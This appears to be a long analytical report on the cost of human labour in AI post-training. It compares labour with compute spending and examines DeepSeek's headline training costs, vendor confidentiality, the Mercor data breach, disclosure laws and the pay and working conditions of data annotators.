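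The two totals cover different activities. Vendors' revenue includes work for every customer and every model, along with discarded batches, failed experiments and models that were never released. The computing total includes one successful run for each of six models. Zhu and Kang state that they count only marginal computing, which leaves out the data centres and the research before the final run. They don't restrict the labour total in the same way, which raises the ratio.

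Barber and Denain count computing much more broadly. They compare Anthropic's $1 billion for environments with all the computing that OpenAI was expected to use for research and development in 2026, which would cost about $19 billion. They conclude that computing will still far exceed spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives the same $19 billion figure as the possible cost of training in 2026, after a little over $9 billion in 2025. However, Barber and Denain's labour figure covers only environments, leaving out comparisons, demonstrations and much else that developers buy.

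A final training run can be a small part of a developer's computing costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, with $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research, though the research figure depends on a guess about how OpenAI spread the cost over several years. For the final run of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors working for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

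The table below divides Anthropic's $1 billion by both kinds of computing. The final run in it takes $10^{26}$ operations, which Anthropic gives as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak. If it averages 40 percent of that and costs $2 an hour, the run costs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3600} \times \$2 \approx \$140\ \text{million}$$

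| Computing counted | Cost of computing | $1 billion of labour, relative to computing |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run of $10^{26}$ operations | About $0.14 billion | About 7 times as much |
| All of OpenAI's research and development computing, 2026 forecast | About $19 billion | About 5 percent as much |

The labour cost is the same in both rows, but the ratio differs by a factor of more than 130. The higher ratio also assumes that only one model uses all the environments. If seven models shared them, labour would cost about as much as final-run computing.

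For a company's overall budget, the sensible comparison is between all its labour and all its computing. No public source gives both, but Mercor's sales allow a rough test. Half of OpenAI's forecast computing spending for 2026 is $9.5 billion, 17 times what model makers paid Mercor in the first half of the year. All vendors together would have to sell model makers 17 times as much as Mercor did to match OpenAI's computing alone. Purchased human data is therefore very probably a small part of what the leading developers spend.

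OpenAI's old forecast of $500 million for data supports this conclusion. It isn't clear which year the forecast was for, but the amount would be 10 percent of the company's spending on research and development computing in 2024 and less than 3 percent of the forecast for 2026. The computing forecasts have also grown since then, and The Decoder reports that by early 2026 OpenAI expected training expenses of nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade.

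Salaries make a much bigger difference. The Energy Mag reports that OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including staff and computing. (The computing forecast for 2026 happens to be the same figure.) If training cost a little over $9 billion, as OpenAI had expected, nearly $10 billion remains for staff, data and any computing recorded separately. Labour in the broadest sense may therefore cost about as much as computing. But many of these employees work on pretraining or infrastructure, so this is an upper limit for post-training labour, and the real figure is probably much lower.

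### Case studies and the 88-fold growth figure

Zhu and Kang also examine two models whose makers published the computing cost and the number of training examples. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which at the same price would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

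These ratios depend almost entirely on the assumed price of $100 per example. The data and the computing would cost the same at about $3.60 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. Any example that takes an expert more than a few minutes would cost more than that. But Zhu and Kang note that the $100 applies only if a person labels the example, and a developer can also take examples from another model or from existing collections of problems. The computing costs also cover only improving an existing model, since nobody could pretrain a capable one for $360. The case studies show that hand-made data could easily cost more than a short training run, but they don't establish what the two teams paid.

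Zhu and Kang estimate that data-labelling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs for final training runs rose only 1.3-fold. They attribute the increase in labelling costs largely to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue faster than any other company. They don't expect such growth to continue.

Growth of 88-fold is hard to believe for the whole industry. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. If Mercor grew from $1 million to $100 million between 2023 and 2024, 88-fold growth in the two companies' combined revenue would mean that they earned only about $11 million in 2023, $10 million of it at Scale AI. Yet by Lambert's prices, Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 cost $7 million to $28 million that year, so one customer's order for one model could have exceeded that total.

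If Scale AI's revenue only doubled in 2024, the companies' combined revenue would have grown about 2.2-fold. Mercor's hundredfold rise barely affects this figure because the company was still so small. Averaging the companies' growth rates without weighting them by size could produce a figure near 88, but that average is a poor measure of how much more developers spent.

Mercor's growth has slowed since then, but it is still fast. The Information reports that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70 percent higher than in all of 2025, which puts the 2025 total at about $361 million. Doubling the half-year figure gives annual growth of about 3.4-fold. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. On these figures, spending on labour isn't obviously catching up with spending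 on computing.

### How much computing a model takes

Developers usually keep the amount of computing used to train their models secret for competitive reasons. But in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and some took considerably fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said outsiders had generally overestimated the amount.

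backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the limit includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. In a reply, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov halved an earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 processors to about 25,000. The commenter also points out that a limit on "most" models allows the largest ones to exceed it.

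An error of this size matters to anyone who compares labour with final training runs. If the computing costs half as much as an outsider thinks, the ratio of labour to computing doubles. Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 would become 6.2 if they had made the same mistake, although Anthropic's statement concerns later models than theirs. Forecasts have the same problem. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend they found in 2024 and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Some of the largest may yet do so, but most of Anthropic's 2026 runs cost $140 million or less.

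The statement hardly affects comparisons with total computing expense, which is easier to observe. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing records $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). You puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. The nine-month total would pay for about 135 final runs at $140 million each. Much of it presumably went on answering customers' requests and running experiments, so the computing bill can be enormous even if final runs are efficient.

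### How much a training task is worth

The vendor Mechanize argues that developers should pay more for tasks because computing is so expensive. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, set out the calculation behind the company's figure of $2,400 of computing per task. They assume that each of a model's attempts at a task takes 500,000 tokens and that a million tokens cost $15, the price xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. One attempt therefore costs $7.50. DeepSeek made 64 attempts per task when it trained R1, which would come to $480. If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is

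$$\$7.50 \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. When the article appeared in August 2025, Mechanize was seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt on advanced tasks and expected fivefold growth within a year. At 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480, so Mechanize considered it inefficient even then to spend much less than $500 on a task. It predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

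They reason that data and computing complement each other, so a poor task wastes the computing that a developer spends on it. This is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't follow that a task should cost as much as its computing. Suppose that a developer can buy many tasks at price $p$, each of which uses computing worth $C$. Paying an extra $\Delta$ for a better task makes sense only if the benefit of training on it rises by a larger proportion than the cost:

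$$\text{required gain} > \frac{\Delta}{p + C}$$

If computing costs $2,400, replacing a $200 task with a $1,000 task raises the total cost from $2,600 to $3,400. To be worth the extra money, the better task has to be at least 31 percent more useful, which seems quite possible if the cheaper one has a faulty grader. If computing costs only $160, the total rises from $360 to $1,160, and the better task has to be more than three times as useful.

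The case for expensive tasks therefore depends on how much computing they use, and Mechanize's assumptions may well be too high. The price charged to customers includes a profit margin, so the computing may cost the developer far less. Erdil and colleagues defend using that price as an opportunity cost, meaning what the developer could have earned by selling the same computing. Their defence holds only if enough customers are waiting to buy it. Developers also train on many smaller tasks, so their average attempt may be much shorter than 500,000 tokens, but some long software tasks take millions. The table shows how much these assumptions matter, with 320 attempts per task throughout.

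| Assumptions | Computing per task |
|---|---|
| Mechanize's: 500,000 tokens at $15 per million | $2,400 |
| Computing costs a third of the customer price | $800 |
| Attempts take 100,000 tokens | $480 |
| Both of these changes | $160 |
| Attempts take 2 million tokens at $15 per million | $9,600 |

Mechanize also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells the expensive kind of task. The article predicts that developers will move from cheap contractors to full-time experts who spend months on their tasks, and ends with an invitation for software engineers to apply for jobs.

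Mechanize predicted a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain's usual range, from about halfway through the forecast year, is lower at $200 to $2,000, though the upper end is close. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, ignoring the cost of the environments. Training on them at $2,400 each would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of computing. The upper figure is well over half of what Anthropic spent on all computing, including its customers' requests, in the first nine months of 2026. A developer with a budget like that must either pay well above $200 for most of its tasks or use much less than $2,400 of computing on each.

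## Why do published training costs leave the labour out?

A published training cost usually covers only computing. The developer multiplies the hours its processors ran by a rental price and leaves out the people who wrote, checked and graded the data. This is partly for convenience, since computers log the hours of each run, while annotators and researchers often work on several models at once. Outsiders can't easily add the labour back, because vendors and developers rarely disclose who did it, for whom or at what price.

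### Two headline figures

The best-known figure is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave for training DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model it released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prices 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 processors at an assumed $2 an hour. Nearly all the hours went on pretraining. Post-training took 5,000 hours, or $10,000, less than 0.2 percent of the total. DeepSeek says the figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments.

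The same report mentions human work but doesn't give its cost. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older model drafted the answers and annotators checked them. The list of contributors names about 30 people under "Data Annotation". At $20 an hour, the rate assumed earlier, $10,000 would pay each of them for about two days. The list also names about 150 researchers and engineers. If they spent an average of six months on the model at $100,000 a year, their pay would come to $7.5 million, more than the headline figure. The salary and the time are guesses, but they would have to be much too high for staff to be a minor cost.

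DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that followed in January 2025, has an even lower published cost of $294,000. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks this down into $202,000 for R1-Zero (a first version trained by reinforcement learning alone), $10,000 for creating SFT data and $82,000 for R1 itself. All three amounts cover only processor time, and they leave out the trial runs on a smaller model and, most importantly, V3's pretrained model, which R1 started from. Adding V3's cost raises the total to about $5.9 million, which still doesn't include any labour.

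R1's annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, and a model then used their examples to rewrite the rest. People checked the results for quality and consistency. DeepSeek also trained a safety reward model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe, but does not say who labelled them. If people did, at a minute per answer and $20 an hour, the labels would have cost about $35,000, which is more than 40 percent of the computing cost of R1's own training.

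| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | $5.576 million | $294,000 |
| What it counts | Processor time for pretraining, handling longer texts and post-training | Processor time for R1-Zero, SFT data and R1 |
| Experiments | Left out | Trials on a smaller model left out |
| Staff and purchased data | No figure | No figure |
| Human work mentioned but not priced | Checking machine-written answers | Rewriting and checking examples of reasoning |
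| Contribution from other models | Answers from DeepSeek-V2.5 and an internal R1 model | V3's pretrained model and part of its SFT data |

V3 learned to reason partly from an internal R1 model, and the R1 that DeepSeek released reused part of V3's SFT data, so each model's headline figure leaves out work that went into the other. V3 may also have benefited from the work of OpenAI's annotators, at no cost to DeepSeek. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages used to pretrain V3, and acknowledges that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It says it didn't add such answers deliberately in the final phase of pretraining.

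R1 also relied on work that people had done for other purposes, and exam setters and contestants had in effect already done much of a task writer's job. Its 26,000 mathematics problems came from exams and competitions, and its 8,000 bug-fixing tasks came from problems that programmers had reported on GitHub. For competitive programming problems, DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests, then used correct submissions to discard faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find the tests that caught mistakes.

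DeepSeek's annotation bill may still have been small. R1-Zero learned to solve difficult mathematics problems without human examples of reasoning, so this part of the training needed less annotation than older methods. The figures are sound estimates of processor costs, but they are misleading when someone compares them with another company's full budget or treats them as the price of building a similar model from nothing.

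*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on its open model, criticises the habit of reporting a single dollar figure, using V3's as its example, and gives the elapsed training time instead. This measure includes work that a count of pretraining hours misses. For instance, a round of DPO runs needed only about 18 hours but took several days because the computing cluster was unstable. The team also had to run several post-training experiments to find good settings, because there is little theory to guide the choice. But elapsed time still measures the machines' schedule, and it mostly reflects applying a recipe that the researchers had already worked out.

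### How the work stays out of sight

Many annotators could not report the developer's labour costs because they don't know who the developer is. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* draws on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that Kenyan annotators working for a platform called Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI. Neither company's website mentioned the other. Observers have also speculated that Surge AI owns two smaller recruiting platforms, Taskup.ai and DataAnnotation.tech. An annotator may therefore be two companies away from the developer, with no contract or payslip connecting them.

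Even a careful survey of annotators may produce good figures for pay and hours that nobody can assign to a particular model. Projects had code names such as "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst", and some annotators did not know what kind of system they were helping to train. Vendors split the work into such small pieces that annotators could infer little about the project from their tasks. Vendors also warned them not to reveal too much about the work, presumably because clients had asked for confidentiality.

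Public customer lists can be unreliable. Lambert reports that some vendors have sought publicity by naming companies they had never worked with as customers. Developers know what they bought, but the vendor's standard terms often forbid them to release it. Developers also have their own reasons to keep instructions and rubrics private, since these describe in detail what they want a model to do.

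As a result, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. "Open" usually means that the model's weights can be downloaded, but the weights contain no record of who made the comparisons or under what instructions. The largest recent releases of human comparisons are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, and even these do not meet the standard of fully open data and methods. Many new teams therefore use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human data. This makes the labour even harder to see, because these teams build on earlier human judgements but have no annotators of their own to report.

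### The breach at Mercor

Confidentiality keeps information from the public, but it also concentrates it at a few vendors. One of these vendors, Mercor, had three direct competitors as customers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026, hackers gained access to Mercor by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed sensitive company and user data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

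Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026), a repost of a WIRED report. Other large developers began to reconsider their own contracts. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and says training methods may have been exposed.

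These accounts do not establish that a competitor obtained anyone's methods, and Meta might have suspended the work over the contractors' personal data alone. But the incident shows how much sensitive information one supplier could hold. A data vendor needs the buyer's instructions, rubrics and tasks to do its job, and a competitor could use them to work out which skills the buyer was trying to improve and what it counted as a good answer. Someone who copied the records of a vendor with several large customers could compare those customers' plans.

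A developer's methods can leak through hackers or through employees who move from one vendor to another, even if its own staff keep them secret. In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor over a former Scale AI executive who had joined Mercor. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale AI alleges that the executive passed Mercor over 100 confidential files, some of them about Scale AI's strategy for a major client.

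The breach also exposed data about Mercor's contractors. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions and lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. One of the lawsuits covers more than 40,000 people. Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored their computers and shared the results with clients, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If the allegations are true, clients could see what was on an annotator's screen, even though the public could not find out which clients the annotator worked for.

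Mercor's sales were still rising in June despite the breach. Developers may have decided the damage was limited, or they may have had few other places to buy the same work.

### What disclosure rules ask for

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT ask companies the most detailed public questions about data labour through a voluntary scheme, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three concern human-made data: its five largest sources, the instructions given to the people who produced it, and those people's working conditions, including pay, location and labour protections. Another indicator covers the cost of building the model but does not require companies to report labour separately.

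Most companies scored poorly. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had replaced many indicators and made others stricter, so the fall doesn't only reflect changes in the companies' behaviour. Of the 34 indicators on data, computing and other resources, the median company satisfied 6. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most 3, so none of them can have satisfied all four indicators on human-made data and cost. Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none of the 34.

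IBM satisfied every one of them, which suggests that a commercial developer can answer such questions. However, Wan and colleagues also generally gave credit to a company that clearly explained how a contract prevented disclosure, or that lacked the information but named the party that held it. This rule is fair to developers, but it meant a company could earn a point for data labour while wages and costs remained secret. The question in earlier editions was narrower, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists wages for data labour as an example of the information sought.

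Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74 percent the year before. One company declined because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell to other businesses.

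The law requires less disclosure about labour than the index covers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers must use the template to report on public datasets, private data from third parties, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, for post-training as well as pretraining. The summary is mainly meant to show copyright holders and others what went into a model. A set of purchased comparisons would presumably count as private data, which a developer can describe in general terms.

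California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to state whether they bought or licensed their datasets and what types of labels the data contains, but not who applied the labels or what the work cost.

| Disclosure scheme | Who did the work | Their pay | Cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 (voluntary) | Asks for location and protections | Asks | Asks only for the cost of the whole model |
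| EU template (mandatory) | Does not ask | Does not ask | Does not ask |
| California's law (mandatory) | Asks for the sources or owners of datasets, not for annotators | Does not ask | Asks only whether the developer bought or licensed the data |

Both laws treat training data as content that someone owns, and they don't require developers to disclose anything about the work of producing it. A developer could therefore comply fully with both and still leave outsiders unable to estimate its labour costs.

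### How much secrecy is justified?

Developers have a reasonable commercial reason to keep some of this material private. A good set of tasks and rubrics takes months of expert work, and a competitor who obtained it could train on it immediately. Buyers are willing to pay extra for exclusive rights, which suggests that keeping the material from competitors is a real advantage.

Test material also needs protection because questions and answers published on the web can end up in the next model's pretraining data, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of skill. *DeepSeek-R1* describes removing about six million pretraining texts in mathematics alone because they might overlap with test questions. The filter looked for matching ten-word sequences, so it could not catch a paraphrase. Keeping a test private is therefore more reliable than trying to remove every copy of it later.

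Annotators have an interest in privacy too, as the Mercor breach showed. Detailed records of who judged what and when could identify people who worked on violent or politically sensitive material. But not everyone wants anonymity. DeepSeek's V3 report credits its annotators by name, alongside the researchers.

These are good reasons to withhold individual tasks, private tests and personal records, but they hardly apply to totals. A developer could publish the hours people worked, the main kinds of work, the countries involved, the range of pay and the overall cost without revealing any rubrics. Competitors would learn something from a sudden jump in spending, but much less than from the tasks themselves. If a vendor's contract forbids publishing even totals, the developer could ask for different terms, because it is a large customer.

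Published labour totals would make headline costs comparable. Readers could tell whether a model was cheap because its method was more efficient, or because the developer had inherited human work, collected it for free or left it out of the sum. Labour totals would also make labour standards easier to enforce, since a promise of fair pay is hard to check when annotators can't tell which company made it. Unpaid time, such as qualifying tests and waiting for tasks, would need to be listed separately, because a report of hourly pay can otherwise omit it.

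Researchers need more than totals, because they can't repeat an experiment without the annotators' instructions. Liu and colleagues got much more useful data from the same annotators under a full protocol, so a dataset released without its protocol leaves out much of what made the data useful. Even a leading company can publish its instructions, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Lambert still cites those instructions as a popular example.

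## Who does the work, and what are they paid?

Annotators' pay ranges from less than $2 an hour to $400, if job listings from October 2026 are accurate. The lowest figures are what workers took home, while the highest are advertised rates, which don't account for the hours people spend taking tests, waiting for tasks and looking for the next project. This makes the gap in real earnings hard to measure, but it is certainly large.

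### Outsourced workers and the Sama case

Developers have sent much of the routine labelling to low-wage countries, including Kenya, India, Colombia and the Philippines. Some annotators there work for outsourcing companies, and others do small tasks on a platform for a fixed amount per task.

The best-known case is OpenAI's contract with Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi. In late 2021 OpenAI wanted labelled examples of violent and sexual text to train a filter for such material. Perrigo (2023), in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. Sama said its rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and the pay of team leaders and quality analysts. The contracts were worth about $200,000. Some workers described lasting distress from what they had read, and Sama ended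 the project in February 2022, eight months early.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all work on sensitive content. That July, four people who had worked on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. A separate case may matter more for developers. Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama sued both Sama and Meta, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the claims against Meta to go ahead in Kenyan courts. The court did not decide whether Meta had broken the law, but its ruling means a foreign client can no longer assume that hiring through a local company will keep it out of court.

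The $2 wage is about five years old and comes from one project, so it is a poor guide to what annotation costs today. Other low figures have similar problems. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* reports pay of less than $2 an hour for data workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa, without separating countries or kinds of work. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimated median of $1.77 an hour on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that many Americans also use.

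### Generalists in the United States

Low pay is also common among American annotators who do general work, such as rating search results and chatbot answers. The most detailed survey is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them, and the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released the report that September.

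The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with a grievance, or with friends in the union, were probably more likely to see it and answer. The respondents also included content moderators and writers, whose work may have little to do with post-training. The percentages from these 160 people therefore may not hold for American annotators in general.

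| Survey question | Result |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage | $15 |
| Median paid working week | 29 hours |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Receive no pay for qualifying tests | 53% |
| Have experienced a suspension | 31% |
| Have health insurance from their employer | 23% |
| Rely on public assistance | 25% |

A worker who works the median hours at the median wage all year earns $22,620. Some may earn more in total, since 55 percent of respondents had at least one other job. Independent contractors reported a median of $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees, but contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage, overtime or compensation for injuries at work.

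People on the same project can also have different employment terms. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, employs some directly and hires others through at least seven staffing firms. Many workers hired through these firms get no paid holidays, and some get no paid time off.

Google's search raters won a raise in 2023 that took the lowest-paid from $10 an hour to $14. Dzieza (2026) reports in The Verge that about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour. In November 2025, Mercor ended the project early and invited them to a new one, which turned out to be the same job at $16. According to Business Insider, Mercor presented the new rate in an email as a way to offer steadier earnings, and some of its contractors had earned up to $60 an hour on earlier projects.

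### Professionals, and what the listings leave out

Vendors pay much more for rare expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific.

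Many of these experts take this work because they can't find adequate work in their own profession. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a mix of laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, new graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who annotate in the evenings.

| Workers | Hourly pay | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama's staff in Kenya | $1.32–$2 | 2021–22 | Take-home pay |
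| US data workers in the union survey | $15 (median) | April–July 2025 | Reported by workers |
| Mercor contractors tagging videos | $21, then $16 | November 2025 | Project rate |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | October 2026 | Advertised |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | October 2026 | Advertised |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | October 2026 | Advertised |

Advertised pay for professionals varies widely between platforms, so a single high listing is weak evidence of what a profession earns. *The AI Training Rate Card* is a daily tally of advertised pay by the job board AITraining.jobs. On 4 December 2026, the median rate it listed for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. When roles in other countries are included, the lowest median falls to $12, at Welo Data. These categories are broad, so some of the difference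 must come from comparing different kinds of jobs.

The listings also don't show how many people get the work. Katya, a pseudonymous copywriter Dzieza interviewed, applied for dozens of projects and got three. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, but only about 30,000 of them, roughly one in 170, work in a given week.

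Some people do earn a lot. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, 茄子 reports. For developers, the remaining third is an overhead of roughly 50 percent on top of the contractors' pay, the same as in the earlier unit-cost examples.

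Sama's workers took home at most 16 percent of what OpenAI paid for an hour of their time. The comparison with Mercor suggests that a much larger share of the money now reaches annotators, at least at vendors that sell expert work. It is somewhat unfair to Sama, because Sama's rate also covered supervisors and benefits, while Mercor's contractors pay for their own insurance and equipment.

Contractors' share of Mercor's revenue may shrink. The company's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46 percent next year and 56 percent by 2030. At 46 percent, contractors could receive at most 54 cents of each dollar of revenue. Mercor could reach that margin without cutting anyone's pay, for example by selling more software, but paying less for the same work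 would also raise it.

In August 2026, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reported that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. The amount is plausible. At two-thirds of revenue, it implies sales of about $2.2 billion a year, which lies between Mercor's rate in June and its forecast for December. The average is

$$\frac{\$4{,}000{,}000}{30{,}000} \approx \$133 \text{ per person per day}$$

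This average doesn't show how long people work or how widely their earnings vary. Someone on $16 an hour would need more than eight hours to make $133, while a lawyer on $400 an hour would need 20 minutes. If a tenth of the contractors made $800 a day, they would receive $2.4 million of the $4 million, and the other 27,000 would average only $59. The daily average would also be higher than $133 if the 30,000 are the people who work in a given week, because fewer of them would work on any one day.

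### Costs that fall on annotators

Most vendors pay only for time on a task, so annotators are not paid for almost everything they do between tasks, including the tests that qualify them for a project. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people can pass such a test and then never receive any work. More than half of the contractors in the survey were also not paid for training.

Waiting is often the largest of these costs. On Katya's second project at Mercor, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone dropped what they were doing to claim some before the tasks ran out. Vendors have little reason to avoid overhiring, because keeping contractors waiting costs them nothing and having extra workers gets each batch done sooner.

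Projects also stop without notice. Katya's first one paused two days after she joined and ended within the week, while she was saving for a deposit on an apartment. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to an excerpt in Longreads. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

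Developers, rather than vendors, cause some of these stops. People in the industry told Dzieza that work pauses while the developer tests each batch, and it may never resume. If the developer changes the instructions and the tasks take longer, the vendor's original quote is too low, and the vendor may cut pay or shorten the time allowed. Buying in weekly batches is sensible for the developer but makes the annotator's work unstable.

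Annotators can also lose pay for work they have done. On some projects at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for this work, a task expired if it took longer than the time limit, and the worker received nothing. In adversarial testing, people could spend two hours trying to make a model misbehave and earn nothing if it didn't. Some of Mercor's contractors switched off the time-tracking software and worked for free to avoid going over the limit.

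Reviewing harmful material can also hurt workers in ways that are harder to measure in dollars. In the union survey, 62 percent of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. A rater for the vendor Telus described watching videos of people dying and animals being tortured, and feared that opting out would mean getting no tasks.

The effect on hourly pay is

$$\text{effective wage} = \frac{\text{hourly rate} \times (\text{task hours} - \text{rejected hours})}{\text{task hours} + \text{other unpaid hours}}$$

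In the invented example below, a contractor has a rate of $20 an hour and does 300 hours of tasks over ten weeks. Each row adds one more cost to those above it.

| Cost added | Assumption | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 paid hours | $20.00 |
| Screening and training | 15 unpaid hours | $19.05 |
| Waiting for tasks | 5 unpaid hours a week | $16.44 |
| Rejected or expired work | 20 of the 300 task hours | $15.34 |
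| Finding a new project after a cancellation | 20 unpaid hours | $14.55 |
| Recovering from harmful material | 1 unpaid hour a week | $14.18 |

The contractor earns 29 percent less than the advertised rate, and waiting accounts for nearly half of the loss. An early cancellation lowers the effective wage much further, because the hours spent on screening and on finding the next project stay the same. A short project at a high rate can therefore easily pay less than a long one at a modest rate. If this project ended after two weeks, the effective wage would be $10.47.

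### Exploitation or flexible work?

Workers' experiences support both sides of this dispute. Many respondents in the union survey liked working from home at hours they chose. A third had a disability, and some said that illness or caring for a child or relative kept them out of ordinary jobs. One Telus rater thought the job could be perfect with better conditions. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

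Critics answer that vendors keep the advantages of an employer without the obligations. Mercor tracked its contractors' time to the second, could deduct minutes its software classified as unproductive, and removed people who worked too slowly. Several contractors said that supposedly flexible projects came with long hours or compulsory meetings. The criticism is convincing for these projects, because a worker who must answer a 7 p.m. message immediately doesn't choose when to work. It is weaker for a specialist with other income who can turn projects down.

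Mercor cut its rate on the project to $16, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that the company would not actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at the new rate. Many did, because they needed the money. Their decision to stay shows that they had no better option that week, but it doesn't show that the terms were fair.

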